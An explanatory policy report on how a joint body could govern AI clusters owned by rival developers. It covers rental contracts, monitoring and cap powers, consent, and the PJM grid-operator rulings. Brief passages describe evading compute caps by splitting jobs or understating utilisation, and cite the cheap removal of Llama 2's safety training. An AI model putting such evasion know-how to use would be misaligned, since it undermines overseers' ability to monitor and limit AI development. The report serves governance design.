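# Joint governance bodies for compute owned by separate AI developers

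## Who owns AI clusters, and what ownership includes

In joint governance of compute, several AI developers each keep their own computing hardware but give a common organisation some authority over how they use it. Compute means the hardware that developers use to train and run AI models, and the processing done on it. Most of it is in clusters. A cluster is a large number of AI chips, in one or more data centres, connected by a fast network so that they can work on a single job, such as training one model.

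A data centre is distinct from the clusters it houses. In *Compute at Scale*, a survey of the industry, Pilz and Heim (2023) separate the computer hardware from the power supply, cooling, network lines and security that keep it running, and note that one site may house several clusters. They put a typical new data centre in 2023 at about 20 megawatts, enough for about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The largest sites are now much larger. SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

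### Owners, operators and tenants

A cluster can involve up to three firms. The owner holds title to the chips, the operator runs the site, and the tenant rents the capacity and runs jobs on it. Sometimes one firm does all of this. In colocation, a specialised company hosts someone else's hardware and runs the building, power and cooling. Pilz and Heim write that under either arrangement, the hardware's owner can use the machines itself or rent them out online as a cloud business.

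Among the leading developers, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have the money and credit history to buy chips and build data centres. *Future in motion* (Muppidi and Huang, November 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have to rely on others. Anthropic is better documented because it listed on the stock market in November 2026 and had to publish its commitments. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). Muppidi and Huang list commitments of $121.3 billion to Google, $120.5 billion to SpaceX, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft.

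Anthropic is also trying an arrangement that separates these roles further. International Business Times UK reports that, under a programme named Anthropic Direct, the company leases chips itself and places them in data centres that other firms operate for it. These partners supply the land and electricity and handle daily operations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. The lessor keeps title to the chips, so the owner, the operator and the tenant can be three separate companies.

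In all of these set-ups, the tenant decides which jobs to run. Anthropic told investors that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and it does not disclose how it divides this compute between training, research and serving customers. According to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, at least 66% of Anthropic's first-half compute bill went on training, research and internal use. An agreement with the chips' owners alone would therefore give little say over frontier training, at least for a developer of this kind.

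### Renting from a rival

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all supply Anthropic and compete with it in AI models. The clearest case is SpaceX, whose subsidiary SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, develops Grok, a direct competitor of Claude. SpaceX wrote in the prospectus for its stock-market listing (quoted in Willison, 2026) that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, a second site, and that its agreements with Anthropic covered capacity at both Colossus and Colossus II. The two rivals therefore run jobs at the same site, though not necessarily on the same chips.

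The terms on which SpaceX can take the capacity back have changed since the first deal in May 2026. Under that deal, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either party could leave on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Musk then described the Colossus 1 deal as a 180-day lease, with the 90-day exit available after that. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," he wrote. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes him saying that SpaceX might need the compute back if supply became very tight, and promising a reasonable off-ramp.

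By the autumn, the deal had grown to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. The amended filing of 10 November sets fixed periods ending in January and March 2027, after which either side may cancel on 90 days' notice, according to International Business Times UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. The earliest either firm could leave the first agreement is April 2027. Anthropic's contract with Amazon is much stricter. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion by April 2036 whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can cancel only over a material breach by Amazon, according to Mint's *Explained*. The Google and Microsoft contracts are also mostly non-cancellable, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

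SpaceX and Anthropic do business with each other despite being rivals. Infobae found no report of a cancellation notice by 17 November, and Musk claimed the next day that Anthropic would probably want another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX, although Anthropic has announced no such order. But SpaceX is only renting some machines to Anthropic, which is very lucrative for SpaceX, and has not given it any influence over the training of Grok. Joint governance would require something closer to that influence, and the rental is weak evidence that SpaceX would grant it.

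### Five rights in one cluster

The SpaceX contracts are easier to describe using terms from the study of natural resources. In a 1992 work on fisheries, the political scientists Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom divided ownership into five rights that different people can hold at the same time.

| Right | In a fishery | On an AI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Entering the fishing ground | Entering the building, or logging in to the machines |
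| Withdrawal | Taking fish | Using processing time and keeping the product, such as a trained model |
| Management | Setting rules for how and when people fish, and improving the ground | Choosing which jobs run, at what size and in what order, and upgrading the hardware |
| Exclusion | Deciding who may enter | Deciding which firms or staff get capacity |
| Alienation | Selling or leasing the rights of management and exclusion | Selling or leasing the cluster |

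Schlager and Ostrom distinguished rights to use a resource now (access and withdrawal) from rights to decide what people may do with it later (management, exclusion and alienation). They used "owner" only for someone who holds all five rights, and "claimant" for someone who holds only access, withdrawal and management.

Anthropic is roughly a claimant at Colossus 1, because it logs in, keeps the models it trains, and decides what to run. SpaceX keeps title, collects the rent, and can choose another tenant when the contract ends. Nothing in the reported terms suggests that SpaceX gave up the right to sell the site. So a firm can keep title, income and the right to sell while someone else decides which jobs run on its chips, and this already happens on a very large scale.

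Company law similarly separates income from control. The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describe a single share with 50.1% of the general vote and no economic rights, which the founders will hold through a company of their own. Another class of stock, held mostly by strategic business partners, has the ordinary economic rights but no vote unless the law requires one.

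Renting out chips temporarily transfers nearly the whole right of management over them. Joint governance could work with a much smaller transfer, because this right can be divided, for instance by the size or purpose of a job. An owner could share decisions about its few largest training runs and make all other decisions alone.

On a rented cluster, though, that share has to come from both the owner and the tenant, because a scheme that signed up only one of them would leave a gap. If Anthropic, the tenant, agreed to limits on its training and SpaceX, the owner, did not, SpaceX could end the contract with 90 days' notice and then run whatever it liked on the same chips. If SpaceX agreed and Anthropic did not, SpaceX would have to write the limits into its contract with Anthropic or risk breaking that contract whenever it blocked a job.

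The comparison with fisheries is limited because clusters are not common-pool resources, the subject of Ostrom's theory. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines these as resources from which it is costly to exclude users and where one person's use leaves less for the rest. Clusters meet only the second condition. An hour of chip time used for one job is unavailable to any other, but locked doors and passwords keep outsiders away at little cost. The list of rights still describes a cluster well, as ordinary private property, but the theory about why people overuse shared resources does not apply to the chips themselves.

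### What a joint body is

A joint body is an organisation that holds some authority over the use of clusters belonging to two or more separate owners. "Authority" means that the owners are obliged to follow the body's decisions. "Use" means which jobs run on the clusters, and the body may have a say in this without owning any chips.

As an example, suppose three developers, labs A, B and C, own 500,000, 300,000 and 200,000 H100-equivalents, one million in all. (H100-equivalents measure mixed hardware by the number of H100s with the same processing power.) Pilz and Heim give a power draw of 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-chip H100 server. If all the chips were H100s, lab A's servers would draw about 640 megawatts, lab B's about 380 and lab C's about 255, before cooling. These are modest sizes for late 2026. Muppidi and Huang report that Anthropic alone expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts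 this year.

Suppose the three labs set up a joint body whose only power is to approve or reject jobs that would use more than 100,000 H100-equivalents at once. Lab A still has title to all 500,000 of its H100-equivalents. It can sell them, rent them out, serve its customers from them and run as many smaller jobs as it likes. It can no longer decide alone on its biggest training runs, but it has gained a say in the biggest runs at Labs B and C.

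A joint governance body resembles a jointly owned laboratory and an ordinary regulator but differs from both. If labs A, B and C pooled their chips in a jointly owned laboratory, one entity would own the whole cluster, and lab A would own shares in it instead of machines. A regulator can bind all three labs, but it does so under a statute and needs nobody's agreement. Garrido-Merchán makes a similar distinction, in which ownership determines who sets the rules in a firm, statute determines the rules under a regulator, and most of the people affected by the rules in a commons can take part in changing them. A joint body is closest to a commons, except that its members pool decisions but not hardware. The distinction between a joint body and a regulator is less clear when the law backs an industry's own organisation.

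A standards committee may have the same members as a joint body, but it only publishes rules. Each firm decides whether to follow them, so the committee cannot stop a job. A cloud supplier can stop a job under its terms of service, but that power comes from owning the machines, and the tenant has no vote on its use. Musk claimed a power of this kind when he wrote that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that the formal press release contained no such clause, and it is unclear whether the contract does. Even if it does, SpaceX alone would judge Anthropic's conduct, and Anthropic would have no matching right over Grok.

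Rentals make it harder to decide which labs belong to a joint governance body and how many votes each should have. If lab B rents 100,000 of lab A's chips, labs A, B and C still own 500,000, 300,000 and 200,000 chips respectively, but A and B each choose the jobs for 400,000 chips and C for 200,000. Allocating votes by ownership would give A half of them, while allocating votes by use would give A and B the same number.

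### Why developers discuss it

People across the AI industry say that no developer can slow down alone, and this claim motivates joint governance of compute. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems develop. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask anyone to pause. They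 were particularly worried that AI systems would take over designing their successors and that capabilities would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results.

In the three-lab example, if lab A halts its large training runs and the others carry on, half of the million chips are still in use and A has lost its lead. If lab C halts, 800,000 are still in use. Each lab gets the whole benefit of its own extra training but bears only part of the added risk, like a herder in the classic argument about overgrazed commons. The chips are not a common resource, but the pace of the whole field behaves rather like one. Trust is also a problem, according to the experts Nolan cites, because the labs want a neutral party to verify that a slowdown is really happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Contracts also discourage a slowdown, since a tenant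 with a minimum-spending clause like the one Anthropic has with Amazon would keep paying for chips it had agreed to leave idle.

There is some reason to discount the claim, since a firm that says it can slow down only if others do has an excuse not to slow down today. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share offering as repeating the position. On that reading, the company will admit embedded outside evaluators on its own, but other measures to pace development have to be industry-wide.

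The signatories' comments in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* show that they also disagree about what they want. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not become sprawling or excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the developer Thinking Machines, thinks the statement is valuable mainly because it spreads awareness that coordination is necessary. He would rather the labs design the mechanisms voluntarily before the US government steps in, which is the closest any of these comments comes to suggesting a joint body.

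## The powers a joint body could hold over clusters it does not own

The joint body in the three-lab example can only approve or reject very large jobs. Published proposals describe weaker powers, such as keeping a list of who has which chips, and stronger ones, such as ordering a lab to stop a running job. Most of these proposals are meant for governments. A joint body could hold the same powers if the owners agreed, but it would not have a government's means of enforcing them.

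### Why compute offers a point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the early case for governing AI through its hardware. Anyone can easily copy data and algorithms once they are published, but chips are physical objects, and whoever holds them can keep others from using them, if necessary by unplugging them. A large cluster is hard to hide because it draws so much power. Chips are also easy to count, and their speeds are easy to look up. Few firms make them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the number at one to three companies for many steps of the supply chain. By comparison, 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the items that nuclear exporters jointly control.

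These properties are less useful to a joint body than to a government. Unplugging a chip is up to its owner or operator. The small number of chipmakers gives leverage to those firms and to the governments that regulate them, but AI developers are only their customers. A joint body does benefit directly from chips being easy to count. To stop a job, the body needs an owner or operator to carry out its decision, or a technical arrangement that keeps the job from starting without the body's approval.

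Sastry and colleagues described many of their mechanisms as exploratory, and they disagreed among themselves about which were desirable. Later work has made the case more practical by showing how much information cloud suppliers already collect and by putting the possible powers into a sequence. But the legal background has weakened since 2024, when these writers could build on US Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report large clusters and any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, the unit used to count training compute.) President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a joint body could not now rely on copies of those reports.

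### Seven powers, from weakest to strongest

| Power | What the owner gives up | What the body must know | Who bears the cost of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a register | Secrecy about its chips and sites | Who owns, operates and rents which chips | Other members, who plan around a false count |
| Receive usage reports | Secrecy about how it uses the chips | Chip-hours, large jobs and who runs them | Other members if a hidden run escapes notice; the owner if the figures leak |
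| Inspect | Some of its right to keep outsiders away | Whether the machines match the reports | The owner if secrets leak; other members if inspectors miss something |
| Set operating standards | The choice of its own precautions | Which precautions work, and their price | The owner if they are useless; the public if they are too weak |
| Approve large jobs beforehand | Sole choice of its biggest runs | The plan and likely risks of a job that has not started | The owner after a wrongful refusal; the public after a wrongful approval |
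| Cap or allocate compute | Some uses of its own hardware | Processing per job and per member, and what each use is worth | The owner and its customers if the cap is too tight; the public if it is too loose |
| Order a halt | The right to finish what it has begun | What is running now | The owner if the alarm is false; the public if the order comes late |

In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, a register and usage reports leave all five of the owner's rights intact. Inspection slightly limits the right to exclude, and the remaining powers limit the right to manage by increasing amounts. This order is rough, because a halt that the body may use only in a narrow emergency could restrict an owner less than a tight permanent cap.

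The Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* proposes a consortium of states, centred on a register of large clusters. Anyone with a large cluster in a member state would report its location, its capacity and any change of possession. Owners would also verify their customers' identities and report who has access and for what type of use. Without these customer records, a developer like Anthropic, which rents most of its compute, would barely appear in the register. Belfield would compile a register from chip transfers reported by as few as six suppliers: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If the suppliers agreed, a joint body could check its members' declarations against these reports.

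Belfield would also have the largest data centres send continuous, detailed and anonymised usage reports to auditors, who would look for undeclared training runs. One technique he cites is to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared job, but its answer does not reveal what the job contains. Sastry and colleagues warn that a body with this much information would attract spies, and that staff who moved between it and competing firms could take valuable knowledge with them. The danger is greater for a joint body than for a regulator, because lab C's rivals would help run it.

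Inspections let a body check reports instead of taking them on trust. Belfield proposes that inspectors visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the monitoring features. He expects inspections to come late. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, agreed on its model terms for inspections about 13 years after its founding.

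A body that sets operating standards tells owners how to run their clusters but does not choose which jobs they run. Belfield's main standards concern security. RAND, a US research organisation, defines five levels of protection against theft. At the third, a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, but Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached it. A joint body that required the third level then would have put all its members in breach immediately, so it would also have needed a timetable for compliance.

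Prior approval is the weakest power that gives the body a say over particular jobs. Belfield's plan would introduce it in steps. Companies would first notify the government of each planned frontier run. Later they would also submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like the "safety case" for a nuclear power plant, with evidence about the model's expected capabilities, the security around it and the plans for testing it. Outside assessors would review the argument. Eventually a regulator would decide whether the run may start, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Regulators would also decide whether a company may release the finished model, though that is more a power over models than over clusters.

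Belfield thinks the burden would be small, because companies already assess risks before such expensive runs and each carries out only one or two a year. He seems right about the paperwork, but he says little about delay. If the body took a month to decide, lab C could use its chips for smaller jobs, but its main project would start a month late. Under Belfield's scheme, a government could also forbid a company that refused oversight from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips, a sanction that a joint body would lack.

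Sastry and colleagues' discussion of caps and allocation mostly concerns chips that developers have not yet bought. A government could limit how many AI chips manufacturers make each year, which would raise prices and discourage investment in new factories. Or one or more governments could buy most of the newest chips and control their release. They might review the evidence every six months and, if progress seemed too fast, fill only half of each order and keep the rest for at least another six months. Neither measure would affect the chips that labs A, B and C already have. To slow work on those chips, the labs' joint body would have to limit how much processing goes into one job, or how each member divides its chips between uses.

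In a 2026 report, the US think tank Institute for Progress proposes setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research, meaning research that AI systems carry out themselves. A developer that passed a threshold would have incentives to move compute to serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. This is much cheaper for owners than leaving chips idle, since customers would still pay for some of the reallocated capacity. It also makes the joint body's task harder, because the body has to know what the chips are being used for as well as how many are in use.

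The last power is to halt jobs. Belfield proposes halting any frontier run that fails to meet set standards, such as notification beforehand, and possibly penalising both the lab and the data centre. The danger for an owner is a false alarm. If one idled lab C's chips for a week, the lab would lose 33.6 million chip-hours, worth about $188 million at the rental price of about $5.60 an hour that Sastry and colleagues used for an H100 in 2023. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the lab could run other jobs and resume from a saved copy of the half-trained model.

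The people who decide would not share the harm from a wrong decision evenly. If a joint body wrongly blocks lab C's run, lab C is harmed and labs A and B may gain. If it wrongly allows a dangerous run, much of the harm may fall on people with no vote. A board of owners could therefore be too strict with one member or too lenient with all of them.

### What cloud suppliers can already do

Cloud suppliers hold several of these powers in practice. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that suppliers could act as intermediaries for AI regulators, much as banks do for anti-money-laundering authorities. Suppliers would secure the machines, keep records, verify what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules.

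Suppliers already have much of the information. They collect names, payment details and internet addresses. For billing, they record which hardware each customer rents and for how long, and Heim and colleagues consider these records very hard or impossible for a customer to falsify. To maintain their clusters, suppliers also measure power consumption and the traffic between machines, and some measure how heavily each chip is used. They normally do not see a customer's code or data, so they cannot confirm which model is running or what data it is being trained on. For large customers, Heim and colleagues recommend identity checks like those banks carry out on high-risk clients, which can extend to whoever ultimately controls the firm.

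A supplier can also enforce a decision. Heim and colleagues rate closing a customer's account as highly feasible, since suppliers control the hardware and already do this. When they wrote, a supplier could not block one model and leave the rest of the account open unless it looked at the customer's code or data.

A joint body, by contrast, has to get someone else to act. If lab B rents chips from lab A and the joint body rejects one of B's jobs, lab A can block the job only if the rental contract allows it, which is also SpaceX's position with Anthropic. Lab A would also need lab B's permission to pass on B's usage records.

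However, a supplier sees only its own customers' use, so a developer could split a model's training between two suppliers without either seeing the total. Heim and colleagues want suppliers to standardise and combine their reports for this reason, and a joint body could combine them. Heim and colleagues also insist that a firm's use of its own data centres should count. A company that is both supplier and developer, such as Google, would then be checking itself, so a joint body could help there too. Suppliers are not neutral about other companies' use either, because they profit from granting access. Sastry and colleagues, who point this out, would prefer that a regulator set the conditions and suppliers only apply them.

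### How often a body would have to check a cap

Suppose that the joint body caps every training run at 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Real jobs achieve only part of this, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, and the achieved share is called utilisation. If lab C puts all its 200,000 chips on one run at 40% utilisation, the calculation is:

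- 200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second
- 8 × 10¹⁹ × 7,776,000 seconds = about 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days
- 10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁹) = 1,250,000 seconds, or about 14.5 days to reach the cap

Quarterly reports would therefore be useless for enforcing this cap, because lab C could reach six times the cap between reports. With monthly reports, it could reach twice the cap. Weekly readings would show the run at 48% of the cap on day 7 and 97% on day 14, which would leave the body about half a day to act before the run passed the cap. By the next reading, on day 21, the run would be at 145%.

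Lab C uses up about 7% of the cap each day. To keep any excess below 10% of the cap, the body would have to notice that the run had passed the cap and stop it within about a day and a half. For lab A, with 500,000 chips, it would have about 14 hours. An automatic meter could meet these deadlines, unlike a committee that meets monthly. Prior approval makes this easier because the body can set an end date before the run starts and then only has to confirm that the run has stopped.

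The body also has to know the utilisation, and the time to the cap is inversely proportional to it:

| Utilisation | Lab A (500,000 chips) | Lab B (300,000 chips) | Lab C (200,000 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.7 days | 12.9 days | 19.3 days |
| 40% | 5.8 days | 9.6 days | 14.5 days |
| 50% | 4.6 days | 7.7 days | 11.6 days |

If the body assumes 40% utilisation and lab C really achieves 50%, the run will be 25% over the cap on day 14.5, when the body calculates that it has just reached the cap. If lab C achieves only 30%, a halt on that day would stop the run at three-quarters of its allowance. Labs would have a reason to understate their utilisation. The body could avoid disputes over the figure by assuming 100%, which no real job exceeds, but it would then stop lab C's run after less than six days, even if the lab was really achieving 40%.

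Published estimates of utilisation also differ. Sastry and colleagues assume 30% in one calculation, and Heim and colleagues assume 34%. Heim and colleagues also write that a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. At 34% utilisation and the H100's usual peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second, however, that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and roughly 38,000 would be enough. That peak speed is for 16-bit numbers, and developers increasingly train with less precise numbers, which chips process faster. Heim and colleagues suggest measuring instead of assuming, for instance with the counters inside each chip that record how many instructions it has carried out. Power consumption is a rougher guide because it does not rise in proportion to performance.

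The body must also define a run. In 90 days, lab C could carry out six runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, each within the cap. If each run started from the model the previous one produced, the lab would end up with a single model trained on six times the cap. The cap would have to apply to the total compute used to train a model across successive runs.

### Where control through compute fails

Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, so a fixed cap permits more capable models every year. Sastry and colleagues argue that this matters less if the main concern is the most advanced models, because developers will also use the better algorithms to train even more capable models on the largest clusters. A body that wants to control how fast the most advanced models improve can therefore keep monitoring large runs, although it would have to revise its thresholds regularly. A body that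 wants to keep one dangerous capability out of reach has a harder task, because the compute required falls until a run below the threshold can produce that capability. Belfield concedes that his approach would be much less compelling if significant algorithmic improvements arrived or if larger models stopped getting reliably better.

Some powerful models take little compute to train. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP. Lab C's cluster could do that in about 21 minutes. The 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general one. A joint body could set a lower threshold for these models too, but it would need to know what data each job uses, which suppliers normally cannot see. Compute rules also do little about models that are already public. Sastry and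 colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200.

Developers can also divide a large job into pieces. The three labs' original rule covers only jobs on more than 100,000 H100-equivalents at once. Lab C could run a job on 90,000 chips without asking anyone and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 32 days. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend recording both the speed of a job and its total computation. They compare splitting jobs to "structuring" in banking, where criminals split one payment into several so that none is large enough for the bank to report. If a member spreads a run over several of its own data centres, the body can still add up the pieces. It cannot count chips the member rents from an outsider unless the member or the outsider reports them.

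Telling training from inference, which is running a trained model to answer requests, is more difficult. Clusters that serve customers constantly exchange data with the internet, while training clusters mostly read data stored on site and have their own patterns of internal traffic. In research that Heim and colleagues cite, software used only technical measurements of the machines to identify which of ten model designs a job used, with 95% accuracy. That result is encouraging, but identifying a model's design is a slightly different task from telling training from inference. The researchers had also run most of the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, and nobody was trying to deceive them. At that accuracy, a body that screened 1,000 jobs would misjudge about 50, and each mistake could lead to a false accusation against a member.

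Even a perfect test for training would not address the newer concern with automated research. An AI system that designs experiments or writes code for its successor is doing inference, just as it does when it answers a customer. It may exchange little data with the outside world, so its traffic would not look like customer service either. To apply the thresholds the Institute for Progress proposes, a body would need to know who receives a model's output and what they use it for. The institute recommends that government and industry jointly build a fully verifiable data centre, among other projects to develop better checks. Until such checks exist, a joint body that set limits of this kind would depend heavily on what its members told it.

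## How the owners' consent creates a joint body's authority and limits it

A joint body owns no chips and cannot shut any down itself, so its powers depend on each owner having a reason to obey. The owner may have made a public promise, signed a contract with the other owners, or delegated some of its rights to the body, or a statute may require it to obey.

### Four sources of authority

| Source | Can an owner leave? | Who can change the rules? | Who settles disputes? |
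|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | At any time, at some cost to its reputation | The firm that made the promise | Usually nobody with power to bind the firm |
| Contract among owners | On the contract's terms, or by breaking it and paying damages | All the parties, unless the contract provides for a vote | A court or an arbitrator |
| Delegation that can be withdrawn | After whatever notice the owners agreed | The body, within the limits the owners set | The body at first, then a court or an arbitrator |
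| Duty imposed by statute | Only by giving up the activity or moving it out of reach | The legislature, or an agency it has empowered | The courts |

Public promises are common in AI. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies for their most advanced models, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists only twelve companies with a published policy by December 2025, some of which had since revised theirs. The US government has also relied on promises. When the White House presented an accord with AI companies in September 2026, the vice president praised working with the industry instead of regulating it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

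A promise can still have legal consequences. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that they match what the companies tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The main danger is probably that a company misleads someone, and it would avoid most of that danger by dropping its promise openly.

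A contract is firmer because the other owners can enforce it. If labs A, B and C agreed to cap training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP and lab A went over, B and C could sue. But all three would normally have to agree to any change, which is awkward when better algorithms make the threshold out of date every year or so.

Delegation deals with that problem by letting the joint body make decisions the owners have not foreseen. In practice the owners would write the delegation into a contract, so the two sources of authority overlap. They differ in whether the contract contains the rules or names someone who can make them.

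A statute needs no owner's agreement, though legal duties are not always permanent, as the revoked US reporting rules for large training runs showed.

### Consent at entry and consent to each decision

Owners can consent to a joint body in two ways. With consent at entry, an owner agrees once to follow the body's later decisions, including those the owner opposes. With consent to each decision, an owner must follow only the decisions it has accepted.

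Suppose that labs A and B vote to reject lab C's next training run. Lab C has to drop the run if it agreed, when it joined, to be bound by the body's votes. If it instead kept the right to consent to each decision, it can start the run anyway, and the body's power of prior approval is only a power to advise.

Consent to each decision differs slightly from a unanimity rule. Under unanimity, lab C's refusal stops the body from adopting a proposed cap for any lab. If each lab can opt out instead, labs A and B may adopt the cap for themselves, although they would have little reason to while lab C remains uncapped.

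Owners take a risk when they consent at entry, because nobody can list in advance every decision the body might make. They can reduce that risk by keeping the body's powers narrow or by reserving a right to leave. But a right to leave also limits the authority they have consented to. If lab C can leave on 90 days' notice, the body can bind it against its will for those 90 days, and after that lab C stays only by choice.

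### How grid operators direct lines they do not own

Regional electricity grids in the United States have used consent at entry for decades. Utilities own the high-voltage lines, and an independent operator directs their use. One such operator is the PJM Interconnection, which began in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland. Judge Sentelle recounted its history in *Atlantic City Electric Company v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2002).

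Utilities formed PJM voluntarily in 1927 to coordinate their power plants and lines, and in 1956 they put the plants under a central dispatcher. Utilities at that time typically owned both plants and lines, and favoured their own plants when competitors wanted to use the lines. (Google and SpaceX have a similar conflict of interest when they rent chips to rival developers.) In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission, ordered utilities to open their lines to competitors on equal terms. It also set out how utilities could voluntarily create independent system operators, which would have no financial stake in any market participant and could halt power plants that were overloading the lines.

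FERC rejected PJM's first proposal for such an operator. The utilities submitted a revised one in June 1997, with these terms:

- The utilities kept title to their lines, maintained them and physically operated them, but followed the operator's directions.
- The operator handled daily scheduling and regional planning, under a board independent of every part of the industry.
- The utilities could propose changes to the design of transmission rates. A majority of the board could reject a proposal as inconsistent with a competitive market, and otherwise the operator would file it with FERC.
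- A utility could leave, in certain circumstances, after giving 90 days' notice.

This is called a transfer of operational control. The utility's staff still operate the equipment, but someone else decides what they do with it. In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, the utilities gave up part of the right of management and kept the right to sell. On an AI cluster, lab A's engineers would still start and stop jobs, but they would need the joint body's instruction for the largest ones.

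### Atlantic City Electric v. FERC

FERC approved the revised plan on conditions, two of which concerned the owners' consent. It ruled that only the operator could propose changes in rate design, though a utility could still ask for a change in its total transmission revenue. It also ruled that no utility could leave without FERC's approval, because it was concerned that the power to leave might give the utilities "implicit" control over the supposedly independent board.

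Nine utilities challenged these conditions, and in July 2002 the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled for them on both. On rates, Sentelle wrote that section 205 of the Federal Power Act gives a utility the right to file new rates and terms for services it provides with its own assets. FERC may reject a filing only if the terms are not "just and reasonable". The utilities could give up some of this right by contract, and had done so when they accepted the board's veto. But no statute allowed FERC to make them give up the rest.

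FERC had claimed authority over withdrawal under section 203 of the act, which requires a utility to get FERC's permission to "sell, lease, or otherwise dispose of" its facilities. The court held that a utility does not dispose of its facilities when it joins an independent operator, because it keeps ownership and physical control of them, and so does not dispose of them when it leaves. The act also describes coordination between utilities as voluntary, and the court thought it would be anomalous if FERC could stop them from ending it.

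The utilities had accepted that FERC could review the exit terms in their agreements, and any particular withdrawal, under section 205. The court left that power in place, so utilities still could not leave on whatever terms they chose. Martin (2002), in *US Appeals Court dealt a blow to FERC*, overstated the ruling by summarising it as denying FERC any authority to prevent withdrawals.

The ruling also addressed existing contracts, which matters for rented clusters. FERC had ordered changes to every existing power contract that conflicted with the new arrangements. One utility, Public Service Electric and Gas, had a 1992 contract with strict limits on price changes, and the court refused to let FERC alter it unless FERC specifically found that the public interest required the change. A joint body would have even less power over earlier contracts than a federal regulator. If SpaceX joined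 such a body, Anthropic would keep its existing rights to run jobs on SpaceX's chips.

In December 2002 FERC reinstated both conditions, saying it still believed its original decision was correct. The utilities returned to court, and in *Atlantic City Electric Company v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2003) the D.C. Circuit ordered FERC to remove the conditions and not to restore them. The court added that FERC could ask the Supreme Court to hear the case if it thought the court was wrong. Later that year, over some objections, FERC approved a settlement of the remaining questions about filing rights and withdrawal.

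Utilities in New England agreed to limits on their own exit. In October 2003 they proposed a regional operator under a contract that let a withdrawal take effect unless FERC found it contrary to the public interest (D.C. Circuit, 2006). The court had already told FERC that it could not impose its own version of this check on PJM's members. The New England utilities may have wanted something in return, since four days after making the proposal they asked FERC to approve the rate of return they could earn.

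### Where the comparison with AI clusters breaks down

PJM shows that owners can keep their assets, let an outsider direct them every day, and retain a say in the rules. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI developers would obey a joint body.

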